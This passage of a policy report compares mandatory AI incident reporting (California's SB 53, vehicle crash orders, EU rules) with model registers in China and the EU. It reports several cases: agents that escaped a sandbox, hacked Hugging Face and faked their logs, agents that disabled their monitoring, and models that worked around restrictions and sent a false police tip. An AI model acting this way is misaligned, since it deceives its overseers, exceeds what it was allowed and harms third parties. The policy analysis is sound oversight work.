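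He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He suggests that governments start with security incidents, where companies are already used to cooperating. This advice is realistic and might make individual products safer. But a company that fixed a dangerous fault this way would not need to tell anyone, and its competitors could keep making the same mistake until it caused an incident that reached the news.

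## Mandatory AI incident reports: vehicle crashes and California's frontier AI law

A legal duty to report can reveal incidents that volunteers and journalists would never see, but companies have to be able to tell which events it covers. Since 2021, US carmakers have had to report crashes that meet simple physical criteria, such as an inflated air bag. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can require an AI company to judge whether an event shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. In the first prominent case under SB 53, state officials concluded that the law did not require a report.

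### Air bags and tow trucks

In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 covered automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving in some conditions. It also covered driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person remains responsible.

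A crash counted if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed back control just before impact. Companies had to report a crash within one day of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, a tow truck removed a vehicle, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies with automated driving systems also had to report their other crashes every month.

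Suppose a robotaxi stops at a red light and a van runs into the back of it, setting off the van's air bag. The robotaxi's operator must report the crash, although the van driver was at fault. Under the order, companies therefore reported many crashes that the automation did not cause. But a clerk could decide what to report without waiting for an investigation, and a company couldn't leave out a crash by blaming someone else.

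NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now had five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer had to report a crash involving driver assistance if a tow was the only reason it qualified. The monthly reports on automated driving left out crashes with damage below about $1,000. The longer deadline probably does little harm, since engineers rarely learn much about a crash in the first 24 hours. Leaving out minor collisions saves paperwork, but a series of them can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

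The first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver assistance crashes and 130 automated driving crashes over about ten months. A small team could read every report at that rate, roughly 12 a week. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver assistance crashes. Its cars sent crash data to the company over the mobile network, while many other manufacturers relied more on customer complaints. If two carmakers each have 100 serious crashes, and the first learns of 95 while the second learns of ten, the first will look more than nine times as dangerous.

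NHTSA warned readers about this problem and about the lack of exposure data. The order did not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove with the system on, so nobody could turn the counts into crash rates. A manufacturer and an operator might also report the same crash separately, and a company might file several versions as it learned more. Analysts had to merge these reports before counting crashes.

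Companies could ask NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions its system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely did so. The agency still saw this information, but an outside engineer might learn only that a car had hit a barrier, not which software was driving or what it had done.

Companies sometimes failed to meet even these clear requirements. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had filed many reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its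 data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### What SB 53 asks a developer to report

In July 2025 China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California followed in September with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law requires reports from frontier developers, which are companies that train models above a legal threshold of computing power.

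An event is a critical safety incident under the law if it meets any one of the four parts of the definition. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the definition | An event that would count | A similar event that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury | A thief copies the weights and uses them in an attack that injures a nurse | A thief copies the weights, but nobody is hurt |
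| A "catastrophic risk" causes actual harm | A model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | The same attack does $200 million of damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | An agent that nobody can stop shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | The hospital's computers fail, but every patient is safe |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model doing ordinary work hides from its monitors that it is preparing a large cyberattack | A model does so in a test designed to find out whether it would |

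A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

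Three of the four parts of the definition therefore require actual harm. Under the first part, a company need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt. The law's chapter on whistleblowers has a slightly wider definition, which also includes weight theft that damages property.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers can send corrections later. The short form avoids the burden of the Integrated Children's System, whose forms ran to ten pages, but an official who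 reads the report may learn very little.

Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing public reports is optional. This lets it skip baseless reports, but it could also miss one from an outside researcher who noticed a problem before the developer did.

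Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office must restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the code section reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

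From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual anonymised summary that combines the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary of only one or two reports will be hard to anonymise. If there are no reports, readers won't know whether nothing happened, nothing met the definition or companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", as Mission Local reported.

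### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

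This was clearly right for the parts of the definition that require harm, since there were no reported deaths or injuries and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth part, on deception, is harder to apply. Arnold and Llerena go through it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) and find uncertainty at every step.

A report would be due only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. This looks like deception aimed at monitoring, and it became public after Snow had testified.

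The law also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well its models could hack in a controlled environment, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

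The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest to satisfy, because the event was so far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. A reasonable counterargument is that the law names unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as possible routes to catastrophe, and the agents had just done both. But a small example of dangerous behaviour doesn't prove that a disaster has become materially more likely, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI had to report.

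Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible, but the case exposes a flaw in the definition. A company may need a long investigation to determine whether its model was deceptive and what that implies about future risk, yet the state wants the report partly to decide whether to investigate. If NHTSA had written its crash order this way, a carmaker would have had to judge whether a collision showed an increased danger of mass casualties before reporting it.

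The emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Starting narrow also follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for the governor shaped the law, and it guards against overwhelming officials with minor reports. But California has only a few frontier developers, and its reporting form has four questions. Even 500 reports a year would be about ten a week, slightly fewer than NHTSA received at first.

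Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. Companies would also report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or that expose a security failure. To limit the work, a company could send a simple notice first and the details after it had dealt with the emergency. They accept that officials would need the power to adjust these categories, since "unexpected" is less clear than a crash-reporting criterion such as "an air bag inflated".

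Officials also have to sort the incident information they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer, is a report on carrying out the law. It treats this sorting as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. An official who received OpenAI's four answers in July would have needed to recognise their importance, ask for the logs and find someone able to read them.

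### OpenAI asks for a stricter law, then faces a lawsuit

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for laws that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that 18 days later OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout a model's development.

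This proposal would cover the Hugging Face case much better than the current law because it doesn't depend on injuries or forecasts of catastrophe, but it is closely tailored to that case. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The proposed definition would not cover such an event unless an outside company lost confidential information, even though the event might be a more worrying sign of lost control.

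OpenAI had commercial reasons to ask for stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports one expert's view that costly new requirements could help the company keep its lead over smaller competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay, and it had opposed SB 53 before the governor signed it. All of this gives legislators a reason to write the definition themselves, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

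Other officials were already using existing powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded more information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details about the security and risks of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

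Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company is a public nuisance under state law because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. It does not depend on a failure to report under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

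OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified, and it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Bonta had used such publications himself. Boone reports that he cited OpenAI's October account of agents disabling their monitoring and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Two days after the lawsuit, Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals to expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the proposals, the state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Legislators would have to turn these recommendations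 into law. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Does punishment discourage disclosure?

Anthropic, another frontier developer, disclosed on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

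In one July case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report of the tip, because the tip injured nobody and did not involve deceiving Anthropic. Even if it had, a 15-day deadline might not have helped much. The 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, so a company can take two months to notice one without missing the deadline. The crash order has a similar weakness, because a carmaker without good data from its vehicles may never learn of a crash. A deadline works best when the law also requires reasonable monitoring, as OpenAI proposed for models in development.

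In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

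OpenAI volunteered information and received subpoenas, hostile hearings and a lawsuit that quotes its own research. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to volunteer any. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but it does not bar the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it.

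The order of events in 2026 gives only limited support to this worry. The FTC's investigation began in the summer, so Anthropic's October disclosures did not cause it. Anthropic published them after news of the investigation had appeared, and OpenAI kept publishing unflattering findings after the first subpoenas. Both companies may have expected investigators to obtain the documents anyway, though, and a company that decides to stay silent leaves no visible evidence of that decision.

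The opposing case is that companies under-report unless they are penalized for silence. Cruise left the most damaging fact out of its crash reports even though the order was mandatory. According to Mission Local, Reuters in 2026 linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which had not previously been public. OpenAI also limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine. They looked at 18 days of activity and agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A regulator with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

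A simple calculation shows how the incentives work. If a company cares only about money, disclosure pays when

cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost of being exposed after staying silent

Suppose disclosure would cost $20 million in legal fees and lost business, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out. The company will stay silent unless exposure would cost it more than $200 million. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. Only large frontier developers face that fine. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but they face no civil penalty under the law if they don't.

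Raising the chance of exposure to 50%, perhaps through inspections or protected whistleblowers, would reduce the break-even cost from $200 million to $40 million. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. The state could also lower the cost of disclosure by limiting how it uses prompt and complete reports, much as the US aviation regulator does for pilots who report honest mistakes. But a pilot's mistake is usually small, and few people would want a company to escape liability for a serious attack on a third party just because it reported the attack on time.

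Penalties for an incident and penalties for hiding it therefore have opposite effects on reporting. Bonta's lawsuit concerns how OpenAI developed its models and described their safety, so some companies may conclude that they should reveal less. Cruise paid penalties for leaving out part of what happened, which gives companies a reason to reveal more. A government can pursue both kinds of case, but the more it punishes the incident, the larger the penalty for concealment must be to keep companies reporting.

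### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Hugging Face case would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states. The EU has one set of duties for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing.

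| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident, in four parts | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in urgent cases | Exempt from records requests; annual anonymised summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Same definition as California | 72 hours in New York | State agencies; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers report to the state, not the public | Both passed; New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
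| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential | In force; Commission enforcement began in August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Normally up to 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | Confidential | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

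New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but it doesn't solve the main problem with California's law, which is that a company won't report an event if it concludes in good faith that the event falls outside the definition.

The EU's definition is wider. A serious incident includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition covers incidents that an AI system caused directly or indirectly, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. But "serious" is still open to interpretation, and companies have complained that many of the terms are vague.

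For general-purpose models, a code of practice adds some detail. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it asks developers to track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. Its category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, fits a case like Hugging Face much better than California's definition does. The code is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the law.

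OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to both the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the law required the report to the Office but may not cover similar incidents in future. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes that the Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models but has left the criteria for a serious incident partly unspecified. The EU is more likely than California to hear about such events, but companies in the EU still face some uncertainty about when they must report.

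The penalties are also much larger. A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, hundreds of times SB 53's limit for a single violation. From August 2026 the AI Office could also demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, so it could follow up on a brief report. Its enforcement unit had 36 people when those powers began, according to The Next Web.

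## Model registers in China, the European Union and the public sector

An official who receives an incident report needs to know which model was involved, who made it and which other products use it. A model register could supply those facts. China's lists of generative AI services had more than 2,000 entries by October 2026. The rules that would require entries in the European Union's database of high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, and several governments have struggled to list even the AI that their own offices use.

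### What a register is for

McKernon and colleagues proposed national registries for frontier models in 2024. They want governments to see what developers are building, know whom a rule applies to, and have a base for later rules. If researchers discovered that models trained on a certain kind of biological data can help someone make a weapon, an official could use the registry to find those models and call each developer's emergency contact. If legislators later required extra tests, the official would know which companies to write to. They also expect registry staff to gain technical skills that governments lack.

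They don't propose a licence, so the state would not decide whether a model was safe enough to release.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, emergency contact | Ownership and client lists |
| Identity | Names of the model family and version, release date, whether it is still on the market | |
| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the weights, data or code | |
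| Size | Total parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and how many are active in use | |
| Training compute | Total FLOP, including later fine-tuning, accurate to within 10% | |
| Training data | Amount, accurate to within 5%, and types, such as text or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Design | A general description that an expert could follow | Details that would let a rival copy it |
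| Hardware | Total computing capacity; any cloud provider | Locations of data centres |
| Security | Measures protecting weights, data and code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests already done | Tests it chose not to run |
| Uses | Main purposes and major alternatives, in plain language | |
| Monitoring | What the developer watches for after release, and how it would respond | Incident reports themselves |

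Members of the public could look up only whether a named developer had registered a named model. Approved government officials would see the rest.

The row on tests is weaker than it looks, because a developer that ran no tests would have nothing to file. McKernon and colleagues reasoned that the science of testing was too immature in 2024 to make any particular test compulsory, and that a poor test might falsely reassure people. Their summary lists the provenance of training data among the required fields, but their detailed recommendation omits the sources because developers would probably resist disclosing them.

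Registering models only at public release leaves a larger gap. It keeps experiments out of the registry and makes the figures more reliable, but McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were still in internal tests at OpenAI, so a registry that covered only released models might not have listed the models behind them.

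### Who would have to register

Under the proposal, a model would qualify if its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>14</sup> tokens (small pieces of text or other data) to train it, or if it had at least 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters. For models specialised in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or hacking, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be enough. McKernon and colleagues chose these thresholds to exclude every model released before 2024.

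These thresholds go out of date quickly. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If that pace had continued from September 2024 to December 2026, a developer could now match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model with an eighth to a tenth of the compute, without having to register the new model. McKernon and colleagues propose revising the thresholds continually. Bommasani and colleagues go further and advise governments to be ready to replace compute with another measure.

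McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration mainly through customers. A bank that used a qualifying model would have to check that it was registered, much as an American pharmacy must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. The bank could be fined for using an unregistered model, so it would press the developer to register. Developers would also face fines, set as a share of their turnover. Customer checks should work better than Canada's appeals to people to register rifles they already had at home, because a developer that didn't register would lose sales. The checks would not work on a company that kept a model for its own use.

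In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order briefly required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a level no model had reached at the time. The order has since been rescinded. Presidents can create reporting duties quickly by executive order, but their successors can revoke them just as quickly.

### How a Chinese company files

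China's first filing rules, from 2021, covered algorithms. A company with an algorithm that could influence public opinion had to file its name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Later rules added a separate filing for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a company with a generative product must now file the algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the service with the CAC's provincial office.

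A company in Beijing that wants to offer a chatbot to the public assesses the chatbot's security and submits the results with its filing. A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, called for a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should refuse. Once the filing is complete, the CAC publishes the chatbot's name, the company and a filing number, but not the security assessment. A second company that builds an app by calling the chatbot's model over the internet only has to register with its local CAC office. Both companies must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

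The lists are growing quickly. The first row below comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, and the third from the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

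| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In January and February, companies completed 48 filings and 46 local registrations. In September and October they completed 133 and 224.

These numbers don't show what share of companies comply. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of one official campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over six times the number of entries on both lists. Some of those products may have broken content rules rather than filing rules, and others may not have needed to file, but the market is evidently much larger than the lists.

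### A notice or a licence?

The Chinese term for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. The algorithm filing resembles a simple notice, since the 2021 rules set its deadline after launch. The filing for generative services works more like a licence, because a company can't launch just by sending the form.

In July 2026 China's regulator listed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, for use on iPhones in the country. *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (Sellers, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the listing paved the way for a long-awaited launch. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) and China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) both called the listing an approval.

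The time companies spend on filing is better evidence that they need approval than journalists' use of the word "approval", which may be loose. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The wait would hardly matter if companies could launch without an answer. Nobody outside the regulator can calculate a refusal rate, because the notices list only completed filings.

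A licence gives companies a strong reason to register, which helps explain why China's lists keep growing. It also lets officials block a product for reasons unrelated to physical danger. McKernon and colleagues describe the Chinese registry as designed primarily to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and to prevent social disruption. A filing number is therefore poor evidence that a model can't help someone build a weapon.

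### The European Union's two lists

The EU's AI Act treats systems and models separately. Under Article 49, a company that provides a system for a sensitive field such as education, hiring or policing must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities must register their use of such systems. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a directory of contacts, because the Act deals with risk assessments and activity logs elsewhere.

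Most of the database will be public. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. A reasonable argument for this is that a smuggler could exploit a detailed list of border software. But mistakes by these systems can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay, and an asylum seeker's lawyer won't be able to look up whether software helped to assess the claim.

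Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different duty. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The two weeks can start before training ends if the developer already knows that the model will cross the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its release, when the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would not yet list it. The Commission must also publish a list of these models while protecting trade secrets.

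In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, to which the Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment delays some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It keeps the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026).

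The main high-risk duties now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies have little reason to register a system before the rules that define it as high-risk apply, so the database will probably stay nearly empty until late 2027. The delay did not affect the duty to notify the Commission about general-purpose models, which was already in force.

Under the original Act, a company that used AI in a listed field but judged its system too minor to count as high-risk still had to register that judgement. The Commission's 2025 draft of the amendment also proposed ending this duty. Registering creates some paperwork for the company and brings it little benefit, but a regulator could use the entries to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

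### Governments that don't list their own AI

Some governments also keep registers of the AI that their own offices use. New York City started one in 2019 for tools that support agencies' decisions and materially affect the public. Audits suggest that these registers are no easier to fill than a register of private models, even though public offices have fewer commercial secrets and the government that wants the list employs the people who must complete it.

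The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations in 2024 what AI they were using or trying out. The organisations named 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Registration was not yet a legal duty, and some of the systems were experiments that few citizens would encounter. But because the auditors had counted the systems separately from the register, they could see how many were missing from it.

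In February 2024, Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments. The standard is a form describing how a public body uses an algorithm. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. That looks low for a whole government, but nobody can calculate the compliance rate without a count of the tools that needed a record.

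In the United States, a 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries, so researchers could not rely on them.

All three findings come from the early days of these rules, and Canada's gun owners also registered late. But the people who fill in these forms have the same weak incentive as the social workers who completed ICS forms. Publishing a record takes a team hours and may draw questions from journalists, and the team can keep using its software without publishing one. A Chinese company cannot so easily launch a chatbot without registering it. A finance ministry could create a similar incentive by refusing to pay for a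 tool until the team had published its record.

### How many entries does one model make?

A rifle usually keeps the serial number stamped on it. A developer can change almost everything about a model and keep the name.

Suppose company A trains a large model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Company B fine-tunes a copy, giving it a little extra training to mark school essays. In March, A changes how its own model answers questions without announcing the change. Company C then sells schools a tutoring agent that plans lessons with A's original version, marks essays with B's copy and chats with pupils through A's updated version.

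The table shows how each set of rules applies, as far as the rules are clear. It assumes that the public in China can use all of these products and that the EU's postponed duties already apply.

| | Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's base model | A files a full entry | A files the service | A notifies the Commission |
| B's fine-tuned copy | A version name or a full entry; unclear who files | B probably files its own service | B registers the essay-marking system |
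| A's silent update | A reports a version name, if there is one | Probably no new public entry | Probably no new notification |
| C's agent | No entry; C checks that the models are registered | C registers locally | C registers the tutoring system if it helps assess pupils |

Each of the three sets of rules can produce about three entries, but the entries would not all be for the same things. Adding up entries from different countries' registers would therefore be as misleading as adding up those from the incident databases.

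B's copy is the hardest case. Its total training compute includes the compute A used, so it passes the proposed threshold even if B added very little. But B doesn't know what data A used, and A may not know that B's copy exists. Commission guidelines deal with this by making B responsible for the model itself only if B's extra training used more than a third of the original compute. B would still be responsible for the system that marks essays.

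McKernon and colleagues want to limit paperwork, since one model name can cover many versions. GPT-3 was a group of eight models when OpenAI published it, and the name later covered at least fifty. Under their proposal, a developer would file a full entry for a new version only if it exceeded the most capable version in its family by about 20% in size, compute or training data. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name.

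This rule has a loophole if each new version becomes the baseline for the next. Five updates of 19% each would make a model about 2.4 times as large (1.19<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2.39) without requiring a full entry. Measuring every change against the last full entry would close the loophole, because the second update would already make the model 42% larger than it was at that entry. McKernon and colleagues would also require a new family after two years and ask developers to check their entries twice a year.

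A harder problem is that a model's size is a poor guide to its behaviour. McKernon and colleagues note that fine-tuning uses far less compute than training but can change a model greatly, and that people have cheaply removed the safety training from a model whose weights were public. They would also require a full entry after a large rise in a dangerous ability, but acknowledged that no reliable tests for this existed when they wrote.

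China's lists may reveal few of the changes companies make to their services. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one of more than a thousand filings in September and October 2026, though companies almost certainly altered more than one service in those two months. Registration can depend more on the device than on the model. Apple's service, already listed for iPhones, gained a registration for tablets and laptops in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026).

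If C's agent gives a pupil dangerous advice in April, an investigator needs to know that A's March version produced it. A register that lists only model families would lead the investigator to the right company but not the version. The register would be more useful if developers filed a short entry with a number and date for every version they released, and companies such as C recorded that number with each answer. Developers already track their versions, so filing these entries would take them much less work than filling in the full form each time.

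### Secrets, thieves and small laboratories

Developers have good reason to worry about what they file, because a rival could use details of a model's design and a criminal could use test results to learn which dangerous tasks it performs well. McKernon and colleagues therefore recommend keeping filings almost entirely confidential, which they also expect to reduce opposition from developers. But outsiders then couldn't correct the entries. If a company understated its training compute, a university researcher who suspected this would have no figure to challenge.

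Confidential records can also leak. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. Their proposed registry would leave out data centre locations, partly because saboteurs could use them, but it would still hold descriptions of every leading developer's defences in one place. They also recommend a standard scale for security. A developer could then file only the level it had reached and show inspectors the details on its own premises, so a thief who broke into the registry would learn less.

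The burden of filing depends on the developer's size. Suppose a full entry takes 200 hours and each twice-yearly check takes 20, for a total of 240 hours in the first year. A company that can pay for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute would hardly notice this, but for a university laboratory with three staff, it is six weeks of one person's time. Most small developers would fall below the main threshold, but those working in biology might still have to file because the threshold for dangerous fields is a thousand times lower.

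Exempting every small laboratory would be a mistake, since a small specialised model can be more dangerous in its own field than a large general one. A shorter form for small laboratories would be fairer. China already lets companies that build on other people's models register locally without repeating the national filing.

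## Compute registries: recording large training runs and AI chips

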